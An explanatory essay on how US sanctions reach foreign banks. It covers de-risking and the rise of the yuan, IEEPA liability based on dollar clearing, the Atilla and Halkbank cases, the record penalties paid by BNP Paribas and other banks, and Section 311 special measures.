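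Most of the newly sanctioned banks were Russian, and many correspondent banks might have left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine even without a legal order. Matvos and Neiman therefore compared sanctioned banks with unsanctioned banks in the same country, which had gone through the same war and economic shock. If the sanctioned banks lost far more accounts, the general situation in Russia can't easily explain the difference.

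Comparing sanctioned banks with unsanctioned ones works less well if sanctions also hurt the unsanctioned banks. Suppose sanctions make the sanctioned banks lose 60 of every 100 dollar accounts and scare correspondents into closing 10 of every 100 at the other banks. The comparison would show a loss of only 50. The other banks did lose accounts, so the comparison probably understates the damage to dollar access. It could exaggerate the damage to yuan access, because the unsanctioned banks were adding yuan correspondents at the time.

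It is harder to work out how much of the effect was American, because the United States, the EU and Britain often sanctioned the same banks. The results are therefore much better evidence of what a broad coalition can do than of what Washington could do alone. This matters because the euro network covers nearly as many banks as the dollar's, and a Russian bank would have kept legal access to it if the EU had stayed out. Other banks might have closed most of its euro accounts anyway for fear of secondary sanctions, but the study has few ways to separate the effect of that fear from the effect of the European rules.

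### De-risking

When a government sanctions some of a country's banks, their customers might move to the others. Those banks would then do more dollar business, and the country would lose little overall. Correspondent banks could also de-risk, which means dropping lawful customers because serving them might bring penalties.

Matvos and Neiman found evidence of de-risking in Belarus, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Russia, where sanctions had expanded sharply. Access to the dollar, euro and pound declined even for unsanctioned banks in these countries, which lost direct correspondents in particular and did not take over their sanctioned rivals' connections.

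The data can't show why each account closed. A New York bank may have feared that its customer would be sanctioned next, or that sanctioned money would reach it through that customer. It may also have decided that the extra checks cost more than the account brought in. Some accounts could have closed because trade with Europe and the United States had collapsed and neither side needed them. That wouldn't be de-risking, and Matvos and Neiman say only that the losses "likely" reflect de-risking.

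Banks were closing correspondent accounts well before this round of sanctions. The number of active correspondent relationships fell by about 20 percent between 2012 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* (2022). The volume of payment messages didn't fall, which suggests that banks in smaller countries were still making payments, but through more intermediaries. The decline was worldwide, so sanctions can't fully explain it. Banks also have to pay for expensive money-laundering checks, and a small bank in a poor country may not bring in enough business to cover the cost.

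Workers who send money home are among those hurt when banks are cut off. Nance and Tsingou point out in *Blame Game* that correspondent accounts are especially important for these transfers. If a New York bank stops serving an entire country, a family there that relies on a relative's wages from abroad may have to pay more or wait longer for the money.

De-risking extends the reach of sanctions, which may appeal to officials who want to isolate Russia, but it also weakens the bargain behind secondary sanctions. Under that bargain, a foreign bank can keep its dollar account if it stays away from the target. A bank in Kyrgyzstan that turns down Russian business and loses its account anyway has gained nothing by complying, so it has little reason to refuse next time.

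### The turn to the yuan

The unsanctioned banks in these countries looked for other correspondents, especially for yuan. Matvos and Neiman measured the result by finding which currency had the shortest chain of correspondents from a country's banks to each financial institution abroad. In 2021 the shortest chain from Belarusian banks was in dollars or euros for more than 80 percent of those institutions, and almost never in yuan. By 2025 the combined share of the dollar and euro had fallen below half, and the yuan's share had risen to about 20 percent, more than the dollar's alone.

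The other three countries moved in the same direction. Growing trade with China could have led to new yuan accounts in some of them even without sanctions, but the Becker Friedman Institute reports that the shift remains after accounting for changes in that trade. Banks still don't necessarily use the shortest route. For example, a Belarusian exporter whose customer insists on euros will have to accept the longer chain.

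The yuan was less help to the sanctioned banks, which also lost yuan correspondents and, to a smaller extent, ruble ones. The United States has no special legal authority over a yuan payment between a Russian bank and a Chinese one, but the Chinese bank probably wants to keep its dollar accounts, so it has a reason to refuse the payment. China and Russia now settle most of their trade in their own currencies, but the threat of American sanctions still slows the payments, as Ma reports in *Do China-Russia trade payment frictions show limits of de-dollarisation?*

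The move to yuan may well last for unsanctioned banks. Once a bank in Minsk has opened yuan accounts and its customers have learned to use them, it has less to fear from the next American threat, and American officials will see fewer of its payments.

Countries that aren't heavily sanctioned have hardly followed. Between 2021 and 2025, the yuan's share of their shortest routes rose by only about one percentage point, and the dollar's and euro's shares barely changed. Matvos and Neiman also looked at the shares of correspondents in each currency, which should reveal any spare yuan accounts that banks opened as insurance, even if those accounts didn't alter the shortest routes. They found only a modest move from the dollar to the yuan.

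## How US law reaches payments between foreigners

When a dollar payment between two foreigners passes through New York, an American bank helps process it. US authorities treat that processing as a service exported from the United States. If sanctions prohibit the service, the authorities can charge the foreigners with causing the American bank to break the law.

### Causing a violation

Suppose a Turkish bank sends $1 million through JPMorgan to a supplier in China on behalf of Iran's national oil company, and leaves the oil company's name out of the payment order. JPMorgan is the only American party, and it thinks it is handling an ordinary payment from Turkey to China.

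The charge against the Turkish bank starts with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. Rules under IEEPA forbid anyone to export services from the United States to Iran without a license from OFAC. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, said in *United States v. Atilla* (2020) that American courts count a money transfer as a service whether or not the bank charges for it.

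JPMorgan has therefore exported a prohibited service without knowing it. But IEEPA also makes it unlawful to "cause a violation" of the rules, and the Turkish bank did that by sending the order. To convict the Turkish bank of a crime, prosecutors have to show that it acted willfully.

OFAC can penalize a foreign company even when a non-American bank stands between it and the American bank. The law firm Kobre & Kim describes a case in which OFAC fined two Singapore companies for causing a non-American bank to process dollar payments, which caused an American bank to provide services to Iran. In 2023 Godfrey Phillips India, a tobacco company in Mumbai, agreed to pay $332,500 over a shipment from India to North Korea. Abely and Anderson (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that the case's only American connection was the customer's payment in dollars.

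Using dollars doesn't by itself bring a payment between foreigners under US law. *OFAC guidance Dollar Transactions*, a commentary on a letter from OFAC, explains that US authority comes from the service an American bank provides and doesn't extend to physical dollars or to offshore book transfers like those at HSBC in Hong Kong.

### The U-turn exemption

President Clinton imposed comprehensive trade and financial sanctions on Iran in 1995, but Iranian banks could still receive dollars through New York for years afterwards. OFAC allowed American banks to process "U-turn" transfers, which started at a foreign bank, passed through the United States and ended at another foreign bank.

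Suppose a Japanese refiner bought Iranian oil. The refiner's bank in Tokyo had a dollar account at JPMorgan, and the seller's bank in Tehran kept its dollars at a Frankfurt bank that had an account at Citibank. On the refiner's order, JPMorgan debited the Tokyo bank's account and paid Citibank. Citibank credited the Frankfurt bank, which then credited the Tehran bank. The American banks had helped to pay Iran, but they had debited and credited only the accounts of Japanese and German banks. OFAC's *Iranian Transactions Regulations* (2008) allowed the exemption only if the foreign banks on both sides were non-Iranian and no American bank debited or credited an Iranian account.

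The Treasury had already barred six Iranian banks from using U-turns, five over weapons proliferation and one over support for terrorism. In November 2008 it ended the exemption for all the others, including Iran's central bank (U.S. Treasury Department, *Treasury Revokes Iran's U-Turn License*, 2008). OFAC cited the threat of Iranian illicit finance, a United Nations resolution that called for vigilance over Iranian banks, and four warnings from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

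The change took effect the day OFAC published it, with no public comment period. American banks could still process some payments involving Iran, such as family remittances, donations of relief goods, and licensed sales of food and medicine. They could no longer process the refiner's payment, even by the same route through the same banks, because OFAC had deleted the paragraph that made it lawful.

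### Penalties without a dollar payment

If the refiner instead pays in yen and no American bank takes part, nobody has caused a violation, because the payment involves no American service. The Treasury can still penalize the refiner's bank through secondary sanctions.

In the period that the *Atilla* case covers, the Treasury could forbid American banks to keep a correspondent account for a foreign bank that had knowingly handled a significant transaction for certain Iranian institutions or for a purchase of Iranian oil. Executive orders added purchases of gold for Iran. The rules made some exceptions, including for food and medicine. (Section 311 also works by closing correspondent accounts, but on different legal grounds.)

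| | Causing a violation | Secondary sanctions on a bank |
|---|---|---|
| American connection | An American bank works on the payment | None needed |
| Does the foreign bank break US law? | Yes | No |
| Who acts against it | Prosecutors or OFAC | The Treasury |
| Main penalty | Fines, forfeiture or prison | Loss of correspondent accounts |

A bank with international customers would have to earn a great deal from Iran to make it worth risking those accounts.

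### Where the Atilla decision drew the line

Mehmet Hakan Atilla was deputy general manager of Halkbank, a Turkish state-owned bank that held Iranian oil money. His job included managing its relations with American correspondent banks. In 2018 a jury in New York convicted him of bank fraud, conspiracy to violate IEEPA and other crimes, and the judge sentenced him to 32 months in prison.

The jury had heard two theories of how he conspired to violate IEEPA: that he had caused American banks to export services to Iran, and that he had deceived American officials so that the Treasury would not impose secondary sanctions on Halkbank. The rules banned any transaction that "evades or avoids" their prohibitions, and prosecutors argued that preventing the government from imposing a prohibition could count as "avoiding" it.

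In July 2020 the Second Circuit rejected the second theory. It read "evades or avoids" as one idea stated twice, like "null and void". The same sentence in the rules also banned causing a violation of a prohibition, which nobody can do before the prohibition exists. The Treasury had never barred American banks from keeping accounts for Halkbank, so Atilla had no prohibition of that kind to evade. A foreign bank that handles Iran's gold trade without using American banks may lose its correspondent accounts, but on this reading it doesn't commit a crime under IEEPA just by risking that penalty.

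Atilla lost the appeal anyway. To convict him of bank fraud, the jury had to find that he had agreed to obtain money from American banks by deceit. The court concluded that the jury must therefore have accepted the theory about exported services, so the mistaken instruction had made no difference.

Atilla also argued that prosecutors had not proved he knew the scheme would use American banks, because international payments can go through other countries. Both sides agreed that the convictions on these charges required that knowledge. The court thought the jury could infer it, because Atilla had told Treasury officials that Halkbank refused to make dollar transfers for Iran, and had insisted that a gold trader's companies make Iran's international payments instead of the bank.

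The court upheld a separate conviction for conspiring to obstruct the Treasury's work by deceit, under a general law against defrauding the United States. A banker trying to avoid secondary sanctions can therefore still go to prison for lying to American officials about the bank's business.

### The dispute over currency-based jurisdiction

Abely and Anderson use the term "currency-based jurisdiction" for American claims of authority over foreigners based on dollar clearing. Atilla's appeal did not settle whether international law allows such claims.

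Customary international law is general state practice that states accept as law. On one common formulation, it requires a "genuine connection" between a state and what it wants to regulate. States usually rely on one of six connections: conduct on their territory, effects there, conduct by their nationals, harm to their nationals, threats to their fundamental security, or a few crimes that any state may prosecute.

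In *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* (2023), Dodge argues that none of the six bases for jurisdiction covered the charges against Halkbank. The bank was Turkish and had acted abroad. The only Americans it might have harmed were its correspondent banks, which risked punishment for violating sanctions, and the United States could easily choose not to punish them. Clearing a payment doesn't threaten national security in the required sense, and it isn't a crime that every state may prosecute. The remaining basis is a substantial effect on American territory. Dodge doesn't think that clearing a payment between foreigners has one, because it doesn't disrupt the American financial system. In the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Paper on Currency-Based Jurisdiction in U.S. Sanctions Enforcement* (2026), he accepts that such payments make American sanctions less effective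 abroad, but says that this isn't a domestic effect.

If Dodge is right, the charges are also open to challenge under American law. IEEPA applies only to persons and property "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and courts try to read statutes consistently with international law. Congress can override international law, but Dodge thinks it hasn't done so in IEEPA, in which case the president cannot do so alone.

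The US government regards these as primary sanctions with a territorial connection. JPMorgan clears the payment in New York, and hardly anyone doubts that the United States may forbid it to do so. On this view, a foreigner who deliberately causes a forbidden act in New York is answerable there, much like someone who mails a bomb across a border. Patrick Terry, another legal scholar whom Abely and Anderson discuss, replies that clearing is not a substantial enough part of the deal to count.

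The strength of the territorial argument for US jurisdiction depends partly on what the foreigner did wrong. Clearing the payment for a sale of tobacco to North Korea is a small step in a deal that happened elsewhere, but an American bank's role is much harder to dismiss when the wrong is tricking that bank into serving a sanctioned customer. The argument therefore seems better suited to a bank that falsifies payment orders than to a company that openly accepts dollars.

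Supporters can also appeal to effects, since a foreigner who arranges a payment in dollars causes the clearing in New York. Dodge's answer depends on the requirement that the effect be substantial. But the six connections aren't a complete list, and some lawyers ask only whether a regulation is reasonable. Under that looser test, the foreigner's choice to use dollars could matter.

Dodge objects much less to secondary sanctions, even though they attract the loudest legal criticism. He cites two European scholars, Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert, who point out that foreigners have no right under international law to use the American financial system. So in his view the United States may close Halkbank's correspondent accounts because of its business with Iran, but it may not prosecute the bank when clearing is the only connection to the United States.

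Abely and Anderson used the 127 enforcement actions that OFAC made public between January 2017 and January 2025 to measure how much American enforcement depends on who is right, a question they don't answer.

| American connection | Actions | Penalties and settlements |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar clearing only | 18 | $1.2 billion |
| Dollar clearing and, in most cases, another connection | 8 | $675 million |
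| No reliance on dollar clearing | 101 | $1.2 billion |

The first two groups make up 20 percent of the actions but 60 percent of the money. Much of that money came from a few large bank cases. The Standard Chartered settlement alone supplied about a third of it, and that case had another American connection besides clearing. If courts agreed with Dodge, the share that would disappear is therefore probably closer to the 39 percent that came from cases based on clearing alone.

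OFAC brought 15 more actions between President Trump's return to office in January 2025 and May 15, 2026, and none relied on clearing alone. This could reflect a change of policy, but the number of actions is small. If each had the same 14 percent chance of relying on clearing alone as in the earlier period, there would still be about a one in ten chance that none of the 15 did.

### The Halkbank prosecution

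Turkey paid for Iranian oil and gas through accounts at Halkbank that belonged to Iran's central bank and its state energy companies. American sanctions kept Iran from freely withdrawing the money to spend around the world. Prosecutors alleged that between about 2012 and 2016 Halkbank helped Iran access roughly $20 billion.

The bank's main partner was Reza Zarrab, a gold trader whose companies made payments for Iran. Prosecutors alleged that participants in the scheme turned oil money into gold and cash, used front companies in Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates, and invented food shipments to exploit the exception for humanitarian trade. They also alleged that Iranian and Turkish officials protected the scheme, some in return for bribes worth tens of millions of dollars. US agents arrested Zarrab in Miami in 2016. He pleaded guilty and testified against Atilla.

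The evidence at Atilla's trial showed hundreds of millions of dollars passing through American banks, less than 5 percent of the $20 billion at issue. If those figures are right, the theory about exported services directly covered only a small part of the money, and the United States had to rely mainly on the threat of secondary sanctions for the rest.

Prosecutors charged Halkbank itself in October 2019 with fraud, money laundering and conspiracy, including conspiracy to violate IEEPA. The bank pleaded not guilty and argued that, because it was state-owned, it was immune from prosecution. The trial judge, Richard Berman, disagreed in 2020, and the Second Circuit upheld his ruling in 2021 on different grounds.

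The Supreme Court ruled 7–2 in 2023 that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the statute Halkbank relied on, covers only civil cases, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can the Supreme Court "Develop and Apply Customary International Law"?* reports. But it told the Second Circuit to consider more fully whether older common law protected the bank. The Second Circuit found in October 2024 that it did not, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *No. 24-1144* (2025) records that the justices refused a further appeal on October 6, 2025. These rulings settled whether the bank was immune but did not resolve Dodge's objection.

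The Trump administration had just won the right to put Halkbank on trial by arguing against immunity in that last appeal, but it was also discussing with Turkey how to end the case. President Erdogan said Trump told him at a White House meeting in September 2025, and again by phone, that the Halkbank problem was "finished for us". Turkish officials had suggested paying about $100 million, according to two sources cited in The Straits Times' *Turkey's Halkbank, U.S. Justice Department agree to resolve criminal charges, judge says*.

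Halkbank paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing. Under a deferred prosecution agreement of March 6, 2026, the government promised to drop the case if the bank met certain conditions. Halkbank agreed to stay out of transactions that benefit Iran and to hire an expert to review its compliance with sanctions and money-laundering rules. Ernst & Young's Turkish affiliate finished the review on May 11, and prosecutors asked for a dismissal on June 10, as Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026) recounts. Judge Berman had questioned the lack of any payment at a hearing in March, but he dismissed the charges on June 17, and prosecutors cannot bring them again.

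Prosecutors openly gave diplomacy as a reason for the agreement in the Halkbank case. Turkey had helped arrange the ceasefire in Gaza and the release of hostages, and the State Department had told prosecutors that resolving the case was "an important component" of the talks, according to Banking Dive. Prosecutors also said that the agreement would help curb financial support for Iran.

Five Democratic senators objected to Halkbank's deferred prosecution agreement in *Letter to Acting AG Blanche re Halkbank* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They noted that American law already prohibited the Iranian transactions that Halkbank promised not to put through the US financial system. They also said that every other deferred prosecution agreement this administration had announced included a fine or forfeiture, unless the defendant couldn't pay. Attorney General William Barr had also favored a settlement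 in 2020, but his version included a fine and an admission of wrongdoing. The senators suggested that Trump's business interests in Turkey may have influenced the outcome, but they offered no direct evidence.

Victims of Iranian terrorism lost a possible source of compensation. More than 1,100 victims and relatives hold over $10 billion in unpaid court judgments against Iran, and their lawyers complained that the government had never consulted them (Christensen 2026).

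The administration's critics think it gave away a sanctions case. The administration might say that it traded the case for Turkey's help in Gaza, which it valued more than a fine. Either way, a foreign bank can't judge its risk from the law and its own conduct alone. BNP Paribas, a French bank, paid nearly $9 billion in 2014 for violating sanctions on Iran and other countries, while Halkbank paid nothing after its government became useful to Washington. Banks whose governments have something to offer Washington may now expect similar treatment, although Halkbank spent more than six years under indictment. Halkbank predicted that the settlement would help it expand its network of correspondent banks.

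## Record penalties on foreign banks for sanctions violations

Halkbank's treatment was unusual. Foreign banks paid more than $19 billion in the dozen large settlements they reached between 2009 and 2019. BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, paid almost half of that. The settlements also required banks to set up departments, some in New York, to apply American sanctions to their business worldwide.

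### From ABN Amro to HSBC

In December 2005 the Dutch bank ABN Amro paid American regulators an early, relatively small fine of $80 million because its New York branch had processed payment orders that hid customers in sanctioned countries. Other ABN Amro branches had sent those orders, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* in the later BNP case.

Criminal prosecutors soon joined the regulators. In January 2009 Lloyds, a British bank, forfeited $350 million and avoided a conviction through a deferred prosecution agreement. Credit Suisse, ABN Amro (again), ING, Standard Chartered and HSBC had all made similar deals by the end of 2012.

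American banks use software to search payment orders for sanctioned names and countries, so staff abroad at most of these banks removed those details before sending the orders, a practice called wire stripping. According to Orrick's *New York DFS Takes Action Against Bank for BSA/AML Compliance Deficiencies* (2015), New York's regulator alleged that Commerzbank picked certain employees to do this by hand for Iranian payments.

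In the table, DOJ is the Justice Department, DA the Manhattan District Attorney, Fed the Federal Reserve, and NYDFS the New York State Department of Financial Services.

| Year | Bank | Amount | Main authorities | Main sanctions programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | ABN Amro | $80m | Fed, state regulators, OFAC, FinCEN | Iran, Libya |
| 2009 | Lloyds | $350m | DOJ, DA, OFAC | Iran, Sudan, Libya |
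| 2009 | Credit Suisse | $536m | DOJ, DA, Fed, OFAC | Iran, Sudan and others |
| 2010 | ABN Amro | $500m | DOJ | Iran, Libya, Sudan, Cuba |
| 2012 | ING | $619m | DOJ, DA, OFAC | Cuba, Iran and others |
| 2012 | Standard Chartered | $667m | NYDFS, DOJ, DA, Fed, OFAC | Iran and others |
| 2012 | HSBC | $1.9bn | DOJ, DA, Fed, OFAC and others | Iran and others |
| 2014 | BNP Paribas | $8.97bn | DOJ, DA, Fed, NYDFS, OFAC | Sudan, Iran, Cuba |
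| 2015 | Commerzbank | $1.45bn | DOJ, DA, Fed, NYDFS, OFAC | Iran, Sudan |
| 2015 | Crédit Agricole | $787m | DOJ, DA, Fed, NYDFS, OFAC | Sudan, Iran and others |
| 2018 | Société Générale | $1.3bn | DOJ, DA, Fed, NYDFS, OFAC | Cuba, Iran, Sudan |
| 2019 | UniCredit | $1.3bn | DOJ, DA, Fed, NYDFS, OFAC | Iran and others |
| 2019 | Standard Chartered | $1.1bn | DOJ, DA, Fed, NYDFS, OFAC, UK regulator | Iran and others |
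| 2026 | Halkbank | Nothing | DOJ | Iran |

Some of these amounts cover more than sanctions violations. HSBC's payment, for example, also settled claims that it had laundered money for Mexican drug cartels, according to IBTimes UK's *BNP Paribas Pays $9bn and Pleads Guilty to Violating US Sanctions*.

### What BNP Paribas did

BNP ran most of its forbidden business through its subsidiary in Geneva. In 1997, shortly after President Clinton imposed sanctions on Sudan, the subsidiary agreed to become the only European correspondent of a bank owned by the Sudanese government. That bank then told Sudan's large commercial banks to use BNP Geneva as well. By 2006 the subsidiary managed letters of credit (banks' promises to pay sellers who meet agreed conditions) for about a quarter of Sudan's exports and a fifth of its imports. Over 90 percent of these letters of credit were in dollars.

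BNP staff left Sudanese names out of payment orders, and until 2004 the bank's written policy required this. They also used banks in other countries as go-betweens. A Sudanese bank would transfer dollars to a go-between's account within BNP Geneva, so no American bank was involved. The go-between would then pay the real recipient through New York in its own name, often a day or two later so that nobody would connect the two transfers.

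In 2004, after regulators criticized controls at BNP's New York branch, the Geneva subsidiary moved most of its Sudanese payments to an unrelated American bank. An American law firm had suggested that this might spare BNP penalties, although the payments would still be illegal. The subsidiary had little confidence in this advice, and FINMA (2014), the Swiss financial regulator, found that it had sought at least 20 legal opinions.

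Some of BNP's compliance officers objected. At a meeting in September 2005 a senior executive from Paris dismissed their concerns and asked that nobody take minutes. By the summer of 2006 the bank's lawyers had warned that using another American bank wouldn't protect it, but the business was profitable and BNP kept going for almost another year. It decided to stop in June 2007, after OFAC officials raised the matter with its executives in New York. OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* lists Sudanese payments as late as July 2009.

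BNP also arranged dollar loans for Cuban companies and kept processing payments on those loans until early 2010. Its largest forbidden Iran-linked client was a Dubai company that an Iranian energy group controlled. BNP processed that company's payments until November 2012, more than two years after promising prosecutors to investigate itself.

### How the $8.97 billion adds up

BNP pleaded guilty in 2014 to federal and New York State charges and agreed to forfeit $8.8336 billion and pay a $140 million fine. The forfeiture was the full value of the payments that BNP admitted processing willfully: $6.4 billion for Sudan, $1.747 billion for Cuba and $687 million for Iran. The Sudan figure covers only July 2006 to June 2007, because prosecutors counted only from when BNP could no longer claim that it had misunderstood the law.

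The authorities' penalties against BNP overlapped. The bank's payments to the Federal Reserve ($508 million) and NYDFS ($2.24 billion) counted toward the forfeiture, and its payments to the Justice Department satisfied OFAC's $963 million fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Sentenced for Conspiring to Violate the International Emergency Economic Powers*.

BNP disciplined 45 employees, 13 of whom left, including its chief operating officer. No individual had faced criminal charges when the law firm Pomerantz described the settlement in *BNP Paribas Joins the Bank Perp Walk*. Prosecutors partly blamed BNP for the lack of charges, because it had produced no meaningful records from Geneva until May 2013 and had told them about an American executive's dealings with Iran only after the deadline for charging him had passed.

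### New York's power over the license

A foreign bank's New York branch can operate under a state license, as BNP's did. NYDFS can revoke a license for any violation of law, for unsafe banking or for disobeying its orders, as JD Supra's *Object Lesson on How Not to Respond to Consent and Enforcement Actions* explains. The agency doesn't need a criminal conviction or federal approval to do so.

In 2012, NYDFS first showed that a bank negotiating only with federal officials could still lose its branch. Federal and local prosecutors had been investigating Standard Chartered for more than two years when Benjamin Lawsky, then head of NYDFS, publicly threatened to revoke the bank's license. Standard Chartered settled with NYDFS for $340 million that August and with the other authorities for $327 million four months later, according to *Cuomo intervened in BNP deal to get $1 billion more*, a Reuters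 report.

New York also has a financial interest in these cases, since Lawsky passed the $340 million on to the state's general fund. Export Law Blog complained that none of the state's $2.24 billion from BNP would help people such as Sudanese refugees, whom the sanctions were supposed to protect.

Lawsky let BNP keep its license but suspended part of its dollar clearing for 2015. The suspension covered the oil and gas finance business in Geneva, Paris and Singapore, among other lines. BNP also had to stop clearing dollars for unaffiliated banks in New York and London for two years, as Lincoln Daily News (2014) reported. BNP could not move the affected clients to another of its branches, but they could still use dollars because it arranged to clear their payments through another bank.

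A partial suspension of dollar clearing hurts the offending business while sparing most other customers. Fragnière, a commentator interviewed by Swissinfo, doubted that BNP's Geneva trade finance unit could continue without its own clearing and worried about the traders who relied on it, though Swissinfo did not estimate the likely loss. BNP Paribas (2014) expected no effect on its ability to serve the vast majority of its clients.

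Regulators can more easily close a foreign bank's branch when the bank is less important to the financial system. For example, Habib Bank of Pakistan gave up its New York license in 2017 and paid NYDFS $225 million over poor controls against money laundering and sanctions violations.

### American rules inside a French bank

NYDFS had placed an independent monitor at BNP in 2013 and extended the appointment for two years as part of the settlement. A monitor works inside a bank, checks its controls and reports to the regulator. The Federal Reserve and the French banking supervisor jointly ordered BNP to adopt a program for complying with US sanctions worldwide (Federal Reserve 2014).

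BNP set up a department in New York to ensure that the whole group followed American sanctions. It also promised that its New York branch would ultimately process and control all the group's dollar payments. These changes gave American regulators a better view of BNP's business and Washington more power to stop it. Ten years earlier, the bank had moved payments away from the same branch to avoid that scrutiny and control.

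### Whether the forbidden business could pay

The plea documents don't state BNP's profit from these payments. If it was 1 percent of their $8.83 billion value, the bank would have made $88 million. It paid about 100 times as much in penalties, so the business would have been worth the risk only if the chance of such a penalty was below 1 percent. A fine like ABN Amro's $80 million would have left BNP $8 million ahead even if it was certain to be caught.

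The result depends on which payments are counted. OFAC's settlement covers 3,897 transfers from 2005 to 2012, while NYDFS used a far larger total that included violations of state rules requiring accurate records, as the NZ Herald reported.

| Payments counted | Value | Profit at 1% | Chance of the penalty at which BNP breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| The guilty plea | $8.8bn | $88m | 1% |
| OFAC's settlement | $10.2bn | $102m | 1.1% |
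| NYDFS's total | $190bn | $1.9bn | 21% |

About $160 billion of NYDFS's total was for Iranian customers. Some of those payments may have been lawful under the U-turn exemption, but the state could still punish the bank for hiding who they were for. On NYDFS's broader count, a bank that put its chance of paying BNP's penalty at one in ten would still expect to make a profit.

Losing all access to dollar clearing would also end BNP's lawful dollar business. If that business earned, say, $1 billion a year, losing it for ten years would cost more than the whole settlement. BNP could absorb the fine. It took a €5.8 billion charge in one quarter, but still intended to keep its dividend unchanged and confirmed its growth targets. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that revoking the bank's New York license would have been close to a death warrant.

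The threat to revoke a bank's license is less believable when the bank is so large that its failure would also hurt American banks and companies. But even a small chance of losing the license may matter more to executives than a larger chance of a fine, which shareholders mostly pay.

### Compliance and excessive caution

BNP's records suggest that the early fines were too small to deter it. In January 2006, a month after ABN Amro's penalty, a BNP compliance officer asked whether the bank might face the same accusation and admitted that it wasn't fully complying with the U.S. sanctions on Cuba. BNP then processed the $6.4 billion in Sudanese payments that later made up most of its forfeiture.

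Other banks were more careful by the end of 2011. A British bank blocked a payment for BNP's Iranian-controlled client in Dubai and refused to deal with that client again. The next month an American branch of a German bank rejected another payment because it had found the link to Iran through its own research. These refusals came after the first large settlements, though they may also reflect tougher sanctions on Iran.

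After its own investigation, BNP ended business with sanctioned parties in every currency, which was more than American primary sanctions demanded.

The billion-dollar bank settlements stopped after 2019. The fall in penalties doesn't show how many violations remain, because banks may have learned to comply, or the authorities may have turned to other targets, such as the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which agreed in 2023 to pay more than $4.3 billion over money laundering and sanctions violations. OFAC brought no cases based on dollar clearing alone in 2025 and early 2026, which would also fit a change in enforcement.

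Standard Chartered's second settlement is also hard to interpret. It doesn't prove that the first penalty failed, because much of the conduct in the 2019 case dated from before the 2012 settlement. But NYDFS's *Consent Order* (2019) called the bank's efforts to follow US sanctions "far from adequate" despite its earlier assurances.

Large penalties can also make it rational for a bank to drop lawful customers, which is probably one cause of de-risking. Suppose a small importer brings a bank $50,000 a year, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the importer is hiding something that will cost the bank $1 billion. The expected loss is $100,000, so the bank closes the account. Regulators rarely punish a bank for turning such a customer away.

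### The Sudanese verdict

Sudanese refugees sued BNP in New York in 2016, arguing that its services had helped pay for the Sudanese government's violence against civilians. In October 2025 a jury found the bank liable and awarded three plaintiffs $20.75 million (ABA Banking Journal, *ABA files amicus brief urging second circuit to reverse secondary liability ruling*, 2026). According to Civitas Maxima, a human rights group, the court applied Swiss law because BNP's Geneva business had carried out the transactions.

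Scolforo (2025) reported that the plaintiffs' lawyer hopes to use the findings for 23,000 other refugees who are now US citizens. At the same average award, their claims would total about $159 billion. A settlement would surely be far smaller, and BNP says the verdict applies only to the three plaintiffs. But the bank's shares fell sharply as investors worried that it would have to pay billions, according to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Drops as Sudan Verdict Raises Fear of Costly Settlement* (2025).

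BNP argues that it provided ordinary banking services for trade in essential goods, that Swiss and European law allowed the transactions, and that it did not cause the plaintiffs' injuries. American banking associations fear that courts will hold banks responsible for crimes in which they did not intentionally take part. The trial judge, Alvin Hellerstein, refused to overturn the verdict because he found that the jury had ample evidence that the bank's actions had enabled the regime's crimes.

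The case went to the Second Circuit in 2026. The Swiss and US governments filed briefs supporting BNP's legal arguments, according to BNP Paribas' *Sudan Litigation* (2026), even though the US government had prosecuted the bank over some of the same business. The plaintiffs and their supporters had responded by August 30, when BNP Paribas' *Litige Soudan* (2026) said the bank would file its reply soon.

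## Section 311: cutting a bank off by regulation

BNP Paribas paid its penalty years after most of the illegal transactions, and only after prosecutors had enough evidence to make it plead guilty. Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury act against a foreign bank much sooner. FinCEN, a Treasury bureau, finds that the bank is "of primary money laundering concern" and writes a regulation that makes American banks close its correspondent accounts. FinCEN doesn't have to show that the bank broke American law.

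### From finding to final rule

FinCEN needs only "reasonable grounds" for its finding, a much lower standard than for a criminal conviction. It can make the finding about a bank, a whole country, a class of transactions or a type of account. FinCEN's *Proposal of Special Measure Regarding Banque Misr UAE* (2026), which concerns the five Emirati branches of an Egyptian state-owned bank, goes through the legal steps.

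FinCEN first consults the Secretary of State and the Attorney General. For a bank, it considers how heavily money launderers, terrorists or weapons programs use the bank, how much legitimate business it does, and whether action would help prevent financial crime. The law doesn't specify how to weigh these factors. FinCEN admitted it had limited knowledge of Banque Misr's legitimate business in the Emirates, but it assumed there was some and decided that the risk mattered more.

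It then chooses one or more of five "special measures".

| Measure | What American banks have to do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Record or report certain transactions, including who took part |
| 2 | Find out who really owns American accounts that foreigners hold |
| 3 | Identify the foreign bank's customers who can draw directly on its American account |
| 4 | Identify the foreign bank's customers whose payments go through its ordinary correspondent account |
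| 5 | Close the foreign bank's correspondent accounts, or keep them only on certain conditions |

The first four measures strengthen the panopticon effect, while the fifth uses the chokepoint effect. FinCEN can combine them, as it did when it proposed the first and fifth together against Rmeiti Exchange, a Lebanese money exchange house (FinCEN, 2013). It can impose any of the first four by temporary order, but the fifth requires a regulation.

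FinCEN must also consider whether other countries are taking similar action, what the measure would cost American banks, whether it would disrupt the payment system or lawful business, and how it would affect national security and foreign policy. It consults the Federal Reserve and other regulators on these questions.

FinCEN usually publishes the finding and the proposed regulation together and invites comments. In the Banque Misr case, the comment period was 30 days. FinCEN must consider the comments before issuing a final rule, and it can also amend the proposal, withdraw it or leave it pending. American banks have no legal duty to close the accounts until a final rule takes effect.

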